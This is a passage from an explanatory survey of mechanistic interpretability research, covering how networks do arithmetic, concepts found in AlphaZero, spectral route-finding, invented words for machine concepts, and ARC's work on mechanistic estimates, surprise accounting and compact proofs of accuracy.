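They do disagree about whether the model computes a sum before it produces an answer. Nikankin and colleagues emphasise an unordered collection of rules, although some of the neurons they describe pass information to later neurons instead of supporting an answer directly. The swaps between months and numbers are good evidence for an ordered process, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. If separate rules led straight from "six" and "August" to "February", there would be no reason to expect the same activations to produce 14 in an addition problem. The heuristics probably describe many individual neurons fairly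 well, but they leave out the intermediate sum that connects those neurons.

It is harder to say how much of the computation anyone has explained, because each team measured something different:

- Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the sums. Replacing those neurons' inputs with formulas based on the helix kept about 75% of that performance, so the formulas probably get around 60% of sums right.
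- The 91% in Nikankin and colleagues' study is the share of important neurons that fit a pattern. It isn't the share of answers that the patterns can produce.
- Feucht and colleagues' 86% depends on 28 neurons in one layer, with the rest of the model intact.
- Naganna and colleagues cover only the late feed-forward layers, and leave out how the numbers get there.
- The traces of Claude explain particular sums, so they don't provide a percentage for addition as a whole.

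In the small network trained on modular addition, researchers replaced most of the neurons with formulas, and the network worked as well as before. Nobody in these studies has done that for all of addition in a large language model. The studies also mostly cover numbers that fit in one token. Gemma-2-9B takes each digit as a separate token, so it must also have a way to combine the digits.

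## Could a network run an algorithm that people have no words for?

The researchers who studied addition in language models already knew how to add, so they could guess what to look for. A network that uses an unfamiliar method is harder to explain, because most searches start from things people can already name. Network Dissection, for example, could only match a unit to one of about 1,200 concepts. A unit that detects something else either matches none of them and looks like noise, or overlaps with one just enough to get a misleading label. Interchange interventions also can only test an algorithm that someone has already thought of.

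Networks could represent information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts in them. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. It may be because researchers mostly look for familiar concepts. Even when a method doesn't start from labels, people usually judge it by whether they can label what it finds. So the concepts found so far aren't a fair sample, but that doesn't mean networks contain unfamiliar ones. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so many of their concepts should be familiar.

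*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons to expect differences between networks and people. A model 1% the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people do. Networks can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which people can't do. Image models rely more than people do on texture, such as an elephant's hide, and some identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should break a network into parts and ask what each part does, instead of starting with a concept and looking for it in the network.

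These examples show that networks often solve problems differently from people, but we can still describe their methods with ordinary words like "hide" and "fingers". A network that predicts how proteins fold is a better candidate for using a method nobody could name, though it might instead apply thousands of ordinary regularities at once.

### Multiplication that looked like noise

Small networks trained on modular addition use only a few frequencies. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, analysed modular multiplication the same way and found that the network used all the frequencies about equally, but they didn't try to write out a complete algorithm. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that networks trained on multiplication run nearly the same algorithm as those trained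 on addition, and that the earlier analysis had put the numbers in the wrong order.

Multiplication mod 7 shows why the order matters. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 mod 7:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. We multiply powers of 3 by adding their exponents, and because 3⁶ is 1 mod 7, we add them mod 6. For 4 × 5, the exponents are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 mod 6. The answer is 3³, which is 6 mod 7. Multiplying directly gives 20, which is also 6 mod 7.

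A network can add the exponents on a circle. If each exponent is a sixth of a turn beyond the one before, the number 4 is at 240° and the number 5 is at 300°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and the number at 180° is 6.

Suppose a unit's activation follows the first coordinate of these points. Here are its values in two different orders:

| Order of the numbers | Activation |
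|---|---|
| By exponent: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 |
| Usual: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1 |

The values form one smooth wave when ordered by exponent, but they jump up and down in the usual order. If we place 0 at the centre of the circle and write the two coordinates as sums of ordinary waves over the numbers 0 to 6, all three possible frequencies are equally strong. The same happens with any prime modulus, so a network could use a single circle and still appear to use every frequency.

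The usual order also suggests a misleading label. The activation is positive for 1, 3 and 5 and negative for 2, 4 and 6, so someone choosing from a list of familiar concepts would probably call this an odd-number unit. The label fits every number, but only by coincidence, and it doesn't help with multiplication because two odd numbers can have an odd product mod 7 (3 × 5 is 1) or an even one (3 × 3 is 2).

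Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication mod 113, using the same design as the one for addition. It learned to answer all the possible questions from 30% of them. Nguyen then analysed it in both orders. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequal the frequencies are in strength, from 0 when all are equally strong to nearly 1 when one has all the strength.

| | Usual order | Ordered by exponent |
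|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

There are only 112 numbers, so the network can store each one's place on the circles in the weights that read the tokens instead of calculating the exponents. Nguyen found similar patterns with ten primes, and in about 80% of the networks trained mod 113 from different random starting weights. It is unclear what the other 20% do.

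All of this evidence is correlational, because Nguyen reports no interventions on the network. In this account, the network combines angles with the trigonometric identities, as in the Clock, but the results don't rule out the Pizza. They do strongly suggest that the network represents numbers by their exponents.

Nguyen recommends choosing an analysis that suits the mathematical structure of the task. That works for multiplication because mathematicians know its structure, but nobody knows the corresponding structure for most of what a language model does. Even in arithmetic, this approach isn't always enough. Nguyen also trained a two-layer transformer that computes powers mod 41 perfectly, but hasn't yet worked out how it does so.

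### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations and found many (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people don't already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

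They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring continuations, so they could compare the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered. They represented a concept as a weighted sum of a layer's activations that scores each position. They looked for weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gave the chosen continuation a score at least as high as the worse ones at every step. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the comparison.

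This produced many candidates, which they narrowed down in two stages:

- They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in a concept's positions, could learn from examples of the concept and do better on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- They tested whether patterns of activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

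Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
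| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without that weakness, White would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

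The grandmasters' improvement may not have come from learning these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons about a concept with lessons from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The same comparison would have addressed this problem with the grandmasters, but the researchers didn't make it.

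Schut and colleagues recovered concepts from AlphaZero, but not an algorithm. The weights they found pick out positions whose activations have something in common, but don't show how the network detects this common feature or uses it to choose a move. The method also doesn't describe the concepts in words. The researchers wrote their own description, about exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic goals, and warn that it may not capture the whole concept.

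People can also learn from a machine's moves without looking inside it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how human Go players improved, partly by abandoning traditional strategies, after the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol.

### Finding a route by its spectrum

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, came much closer to recovering a full algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers to find the shortest route between two points. Each prompt listed the connections between up to ten points, like roads between towns, followed by a start and a destination. One model got 99.42% of routes right on maps that were not in its training data.

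The textbook algorithms for this task keep track of the shortest known distance to each town. Cohen and colleagues found no sign of those. The first layer seemed to place the roads in a space where roads close together on the map have similar coordinates. Mathematicians can calculate coordinates like these from a table with a row and a column for every road. The table has 1 where a road meets itself in the diagonal, 0 for two roads that don't meet, and

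−1/√(*mn*)

for two roads that do, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of other roads that each one meets. The coordinates come from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. The set of scaling factors is the spectrum, which gives the method its name.

Suppose there are four roads, A–B, B–C, C–D and B–E. The most useful eigenvector gives them these coordinates:

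| Road | A–B | B–E | B–C | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | −0.44 | −0.44 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

To get from A to D, we repeatedly take the road from our current town that is closest to any road at the destination. The only road from A leads to B. From B, the road to C is 0.44 away from C–D, while the road to E is 1.17 away, so we go to C and then to D.

Cohen and colleagues call this algorithm Spectral Line Navigation. In one model's first layer, the distances between roads had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances the algorithm uses. In the second layer, some attention heads focused on roads at the current town and others on roads at the destination, as the algorithm requires. The researchers also wrote the algorithm as an ordinary program, which found 99.32% of the shortest routes.

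The close match between 99.32% and 99.42% is weak evidence that the program works the way the model does, because any two methods that are nearly always right will have similar scores. One coordinate per road was enough for only about 80% of maps, and the researchers used more for the others, apparently adjusting the number to suit each map. A better test would check whether the program and the model fail on the same maps, or choose the same route when several are equally short.

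They also predicted that a model would fail if a map could have more roads than the model has activations for each token. A model with 32 activations per token learned maps of up to 25 roads but not 35 or 45, while one with 64 learned maps of 45. This fits the prediction, but larger models tend to do better whatever method they use. Researchers could learn more by intervening, for example by changing a road's activations so that the road seems closer to the destination and checking whether the model then takes it.

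*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes a different algorithm for transformers on a similar task. In that account, the activations for each town record which other towns can be reached from it, and each layer merges these records to cover longer routes. The two studies trained different models, so both accounts could be right.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

Discrete logarithms were new to the analysis of these networks, but mathematicians have known about them for two centuries. Nguyen notes that Doshi and colleagues had found them in weights they derived mathematically for the same task. Spectral Line Navigation may be new to the literature, though Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier spectral method for shortest paths and a similar algorithm that other researchers had found in a network. Both algorithms are easy enough to explain once someone has thought of them.

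The chess concepts are harder to classify. Schut and colleagues' novelty test shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but people may understand a plan they rarely play. The grandmasters' progress suggests that people can learn at least some of these concepts, even if nobody can yet describe them well.

None of this is evidence of a concept that people could never understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that are effectively impossible to translate into human terms, not for ones that people could learn with effort. According to the paper, interpretability depends on the conjecture that few alien concepts are vital to what networks do.

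Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that a network could contain concepts that people have no words for. We can put all finite descriptions in a numbered list. If activations can take infinitely many values, there are too many ways of dividing them into two groups to fit on such a list, so some of these divisions have no description.

But Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these divisions play no part in what a network does. Any distinction a network makes has a finite description, because the network's weights and code determine it. That description may be far too long for anyone to understand, but the argument doesn't rule out a shorter one.

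They suggest looking for representations that researchers can reliably locate and that affect the network's behaviour, but that nobody can describe well. This is a sensible way to choose what to study next, but meeting these criteria doesn't show that a concept is beyond human understanding. The circles in a multiplication network could have met them until someone reordered the numbers.

### Giving machine concepts names

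Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for machine concepts. If an activation roughly tracks whether a film review is positive, calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them to find out where the two differ.

One objection is that people could describe such an algorithm in existing words if the description were long enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that short words are easier to use and combine, and that discussing houses without the word "house" would be tedious. Both points hold for "discrete logarithm". A paragraph of ordinary words can explain the term, but the explanation of the multiplication network would be hard to follow if that paragraph replaced the term everywhere.

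In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They left the model's existing weights unchanged and trained only the numbers that represent each new word, until using the word in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence or flattery. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check its description, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

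On average, the invented words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and the model's descriptions of them produced 83%. One word made the model use "like" as often as intended, but the model's description of that word produced only 32% of the change.

A description can look wrong to people and still have the right effect on a model. One of the synonyms the model suggested for the word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack", which makes little sense to an English speaker. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

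The researchers chose most of these concepts themselves, and nearly all were familiar, so the experiment mainly tests the method. It also checks only behaviour. A description that makes a model write shorter answers doesn't explain what computation makes the model stop.

### Checking an explanation in unfamiliar terms

If people don't already understand a concept, they can test an explanation of it by checking whether it makes correct predictions, especially about cases where a slightly wrong explanation would fail. They can't rely on whether the explanation sounds right.

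Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, built a test of this kind for explanations of chess moves. They gave language models four positions in which a player had kept an advantage and four that followed a weaker move, and asked them to find a pattern that distinguished the two groups. They then tested each pattern on new positions, including near misses, in which the player started with the right moves but later lost the advantage.

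One pattern was "Black has a pawn on d6". It separated the original two groups but was also true of a near miss, so it didn't explain the advantage. A pattern's score was its accuracy on the group it did worst on. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked for patterns directly and 29.6% when it chose from patterns it had already tested on 200,000 other positions.

Press and Golubev point out that their score doesn't measure whether a pattern matches the chess engine's own reasoning. Testing that would take interventions.

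Nguyen's account of multiplication makes an unusually specific prediction. If researchers remove frequency 47, the network should get about half the questions wrong, usually by answering with the other number in a pair that adds up to 113, such as 93 instead of 20. The exponents of any such pair differ by 56, exactly half of 112. On a circle with an even frequency, that difference is a whole number of turns, so both numbers are at the same point. On the circle with frequency 47, they are on opposite sides. Of the network's four main frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, only 47 is odd, so it is the only one that separates the two numbers.

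## What must a satisfying explanation contain?

Nguyen's account of multiplication predicts which questions a damaged network will get wrong, so an experiment could show that the account is mistaken. Most researchers want explanations to be testable like this, but they disagree about what else an explanation needs. Some have listed the kinds of facts it must contain, while others want a number that measures how complete it is.

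### Four requirements

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. A language model only gives probabilities for the next token, while a chatbot also includes a program that picks a token, and perhaps a calculator or a search engine. The Clock explains the score that a network gives each answer, so it is model-level. If a chatbot multiplies correctly because it sends the problem to a calculator, that explains the chatbot's correct answer but not how the network inside it works.

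An ontic explanation refers to things that are really there. The five circles in the modular addition network qualify, because researchers found them in its weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a non-ontic explanation is one that explains grokking by the efficiency of different circuits. Efficiency here is a quantity that researchers proposed, not a part of the network. Such an explanation can still be a useful rule of thumb.

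A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the causes from input to output without leaving a gap. We can give one for the two-input network that computes the larger number. But "GPT-4 counts 30 letters better than 29 because people write 30 more often" is a statistical explanation, and it leaves out every step in between. Stating a purpose isn't enough either, because someone can know that the heart is for pumping blood without knowing how it pumps. This requirement is hard to meet in full. For example, the helix account of addition in GPT-J has a gap where the model combines the two numbers.

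An explanation is falsifiable if it could turn out to be wrong, like the claim that removing frequency 47 will make the network confuse 20 with 93. The claim that the network runs a particular algorithm under some alignment map is unfalsifiable if the map can be as complicated as we like, because some map will nearly always work.

### Matching the steps and not just the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer. If a machine multiplies by doubling, explaining it as repeated addition is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

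An exact copy of the network would be perfectly faithful in both ways and would arguably meet all four requirements, but it would explain nothing because it is as long and obscure as the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore connect understanding with compression. We understand a pendulum when an equation and a starting point can replace a long record of its positions and also predict positions that nobody has recorded. But a description must be short in a way that helps someone understand. A zip file is shorter than the original file, but few people would understand the contents better by reading it.

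Which explanation helps depends on who the reader is and what they want to do. An explanation that uses the term "discrete logarithm" can help a mathematician but not a child. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to nudge its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision, and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision.

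*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns against assuming that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, though some researchers believe that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Biologists may treat a neuron's firing as one simple event, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both describe real mechanisms, one inside the other, and neither is more "mechanistic". Williams and colleagues think the best division is the one that best supports the prediction or intervention someone has in mind.

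This disagreement is smaller than it looks when one description fits inside the other, as with a neuron and its channels. It matters more in the small XOR network, where calling a unit AND or OR leads to different predictions about interventions, so the choice between them shouldn't depend on anyone's purposes.

### From findings to a mechanism

These requirements describe a finished explanation, but they don't tell researchers how to get there from a set of experiments. Hu and colleagues argue that the field has many ways of looking inside networks and no general logic for drawing conclusions from what it sees. They propose that researchers keep returning to five questions:

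1. Which objects explain the behaviour: neurons, features, circuits or something else?
2. Does the network use the information those objects carry?
3. What does each of them do?
4. How do they depend on one another?
5. What stays the same in other networks and under other conditions?

Researchers' measurement methods affect every answer. For example, when researchers copy activations from one input to another, the result can depend on how they altered the original input and how they scored the effect.

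An experiment on mice shows how to answer the fourth question. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone or depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either side can maintain the activity alone and restore it on the other.

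The study of the six neurons for "an" left the fifth question open. The work on modular addition goes further toward answering it, because it found the same steps in several networks.

The five questions are a sensible guide to what to test next, but they don't measure how complete an explanation is. A researcher could answer all five for one small circuit and still know almost nothing about the rest of the network.

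### Deducing how well a network performs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed such a measure in *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, where explaining a trained network means making "a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss". Training selected the network for its low loss, so an explanation should let someone deduce from the network's weights that the loss is low. The same idea works for accuracy.

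A mechanistic estimate can't assume that unchecked cases are like the checked ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a function gives a number for each of 1,024 inputs, and a first look at its structure suggests that the average is 0. We try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is only 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because we have found no reason for the other 924 inputs to behave the same way.

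The sampling estimate is probably much better here. But ARC believes that if the function really always gives 1, there is a short explanation of why, and someone who knew it could deduce the right average. Refusing to rely on samples forces researchers to look for that explanation. ARC's practical motive is to estimate the chance of disasters so rare that they might never appear in a sample.

The rule also covers the parts of a network. ARC writes in a later account of its research that nobody may assume two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples. Nearly all the evidence about large language models, including the intervention experiments, falls short of this standard because researchers measured the effects on samples of prompts. Such evidence still supports an explanation, but it isn't a deduction from the weights.

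### Doing better than sampling

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its error with the error from sampling, for the same amount of computing. If a network is right with probability *p*, running it on *N* random inputs gives an estimate of *p* with a typical error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

If a network is right 95% of the time, estimating its accuracy from random inputs gives a typical error of 2.2 percentage points with 100 inputs and 0.22 points with 10,000. So a mechanistic estimate that uses as much compute as running the network 10,000 times should be off by no more than about 0.22 points. It could be that close by luck for one network, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network with slightly altered weights.

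A single neuron shows how deduction can outperform sampling. Suppose a neuron receives 3*x* + 4*y* and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, where *x* and *y* are independent random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation takes one line of arithmetic, while an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.29.

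In later layers, the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and they depend on one another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by tracking the activations' averages from layer to layer, how they vary together and, if enough computing power is available, how they depart from a bell curve.

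They tested the method on feed-forward networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had squared errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of compute. With four hidden layers, the errors were about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The advantage was especially clear for rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, the method had a typical error under 30% for events expected only about once in a hundred times that many samples.

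However, the method assumes that the weights are random, which is true of these untrained networks but not of trained ones. Wu and colleagues suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part. They expect that this will require observing the training, and they leave the problem open.

Someone could cheat on this measure by finding the right answer through a very long run of samples and presenting it as the "explanation." ARC therefore requires one explanation to support good estimates for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation also can't be much longer than the network's list of weights, so it has no room for an answer to every question.

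### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's stricter measure asks how surprising a network's performance still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth one bit and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

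The explanation costs bits whenever it relies on something that could easily have been otherwise, such as a weight being positive.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, so there are 256 possible input combinations. Its wiring looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all of them. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads 256 times in a row.

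The last gate is an OR, which is true for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Noticing this adds one bit to the count, because the gate could have been an AND. Each "true" then adds only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, so all 256 add about 106 bits.

The two inputs to that OR come from two halves of the circuit, which have the same layout and use the same eight inputs. Comparing the halves reveals two patterns. There is a pattern in where the NOT gates are, and every AND in one half is an OR in the other. Together, these patterns mean that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true and the OR is too.

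| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Noticing the pattern of NOT gates hardly helps until someone also notices the pattern of AND and OR gates. This could discourage researchers studying a real network, where finding half of a good explanation may score no better than finding nothing.

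Under this measure, ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network. In the example, someone had built the second half of the circuit by copying and negating the first, so there was no further pattern to find. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, the best possible explanation may be a long table of those facts.

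### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

ARC tried both measures on some very small trained networks, which ARC's Jacob Hilton announced under the name AlgZoo. ARC has spent the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 7, the answer is the third position.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Each neuron's activation starts at zero. At each step, the neuron multiplies the new number by a weight and adds a weighted sum of all the neurons' previous activations. Its new activation is the total, or zero if the total is negative. After the last number, the network turns the activations into a score for each position.

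With *d* neurons and *n* numbers, there are *d* weights for the new number, *d*² for the connections from neurons to neurons, and *nd* for the scores:

| Neurons (*d*) | Numbers (*n*) | *d* + *d*² + *nd* | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 | 432 | 95.3% |

The smallest network takes two numbers, *x* and then *y*, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC found weights that locate it perfectly. One neuron's final activation is *y* − *x* if *y* is larger and 0 otherwise, and the other's is *x* − *y* if *x* is larger and 0 otherwise. The score for the first position is the first neuron's activation minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. For 3 and 5, the activations are 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly outputs the first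 position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less exact weights. The difference between its two scores is always *ax* − *by*, where *a* and *b* are positive and depend on which neurons are active. In four of the six cases, any difference between *a* and *b* pushes the network towards the right answer. In the other two, *a* and *b* need to be equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,048.

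The network therefore makes mistakes only when *x* and *y* are almost equal. If *b* is larger than *a* by one part in 2,048, for example, the network treats 2 as larger than 2.0005. From the size of this discrepancy, ARC deduced an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. An equally good estimate from sampling would have required tens of thousands of samples.

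The explanation cost about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four connections between neurons is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of *a* and *b* is larger in the four easy cases
- 22 bits for *a* and *b* being so nearly equal in the other two cases, at 11 bits each

Almost no surprise remained. ARC thinks training probably needed about 40 bits of selection to make *a* and *b* so nearly equal, and is "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding. But nobody measured those 40 bits, so its conclusion depends partly on judgement.

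For the 32-weight network, ARC again divided the possible inputs into cases, but checking every case would have used too many bits. Because the network has approximate symmetries, one calculation can replace several similar ones. ARC made two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both estimates roughly match sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than it was with the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that does the same task with 99.99% accuracy.

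### Where the 432-weight network resists

The largest network in the table has far too many cases for this approach, so ARC looked for meaningful activations instead. After rescaling the neurons, it found a pair, numbered 2 and 4, that take almost no input from the others. Neuron 2's new activation is roughly the sum of the pair's previous activations. Neuron 4's is roughly the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. This is what they do with 3, 5, 4 and 7:

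| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The sum is always the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative). Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same difference, but with one recent number left out of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second-largest.

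This is much more precise than most neuron labels. It gives an approximate formula for each activation, identifies which other neurons the activation comes from, and follows from the weights. But it covers only five of the sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, and nobody at ARC had found similar formulas for them. The errors in the formulas also grow as neurons build on other neurons.

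Above all, ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. It has challenged other researchers to produce an estimate that matches sampling, and has written that success on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough. Hilton still described the target as surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026).

ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand language models completely should first be able to do this easily, since language models can do the same tasks. The argument applies less to people with more modest aims. A network with only a few hundred weights and no spare capacity may also be harder to understand, per weight, than a large model that can devote separate neurons to separate jobs, though a complete account of the large model would have to be far longer.

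### Shorter proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues aimed for a guarantee instead of an estimate. In 2024, they trained a small transformer to find the largest of four numbers, then wrote several proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value. They called this approach compact proofs.

Such a proof has two parts (Topos Institute slides, 2024). The first shows that a certain calculation gives a valid lower bound for any network of this design. The second is a record of running that calculation on this network, and it makes up most of the proof's length.

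The simplest calculation is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.73%, but it is long. If the numbers go from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences to check. At the other extreme, a one-line proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%.

A proof in between has to use some knowledge of how the network works. This transformer attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A proof could therefore check, for every combination of the largest, second-largest and last numbers in the list, that the largest gets enough attention even in the worst case. That would take at most 64³ (about 262,000) checks. The bound might be lower, because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever it doesn't check.

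Gross and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Their proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length. This suggests a way to measure understanding that is hard to fake. A plausible but wrong account of the network won't produce a short proof of high accuracy, because the bound calculated from it will be poor.

ARC supported this work but doubts that it can extend to large networks. A proof has to rule out every way the network's parts might interfere with one another, including interference that is only noise. The shorter the proof, the more these worst cases add up. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of π's digits are zeros, though nearly all mathematicians expect it because no one has found a pattern in the digits.

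ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to avoid this problem. Each estimate starts from the assumption that there is no pattern, and can be revised if someone points one out. When ARC applied this approach to the same transformer, it followed roughly the same reasoning as one of the proofs but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The result was much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds were. However, the estimate comes with no guarantee, because there might be a pattern that everyone has missed.

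### Three accounts of shuffling

Compact proofs have helped to compare rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement, which the network has to output. The order of the rearrangements matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks do this with matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The network looks up a matrix for each of the two rearrangements and multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined rearrangement. It then compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer.

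For one kind of matrix that the network uses, the comparison amounts to doing the two rearrangements, undoing the proposed answer, counting the objects that are back where they started, and subtracting 1. The right answer puts all five back and scores 4, while an answer that is wrong by one swap puts three back and scores 2. If the network used rotation matrices instead, this method would be the Clock, so the account covers modular addition as a special case.

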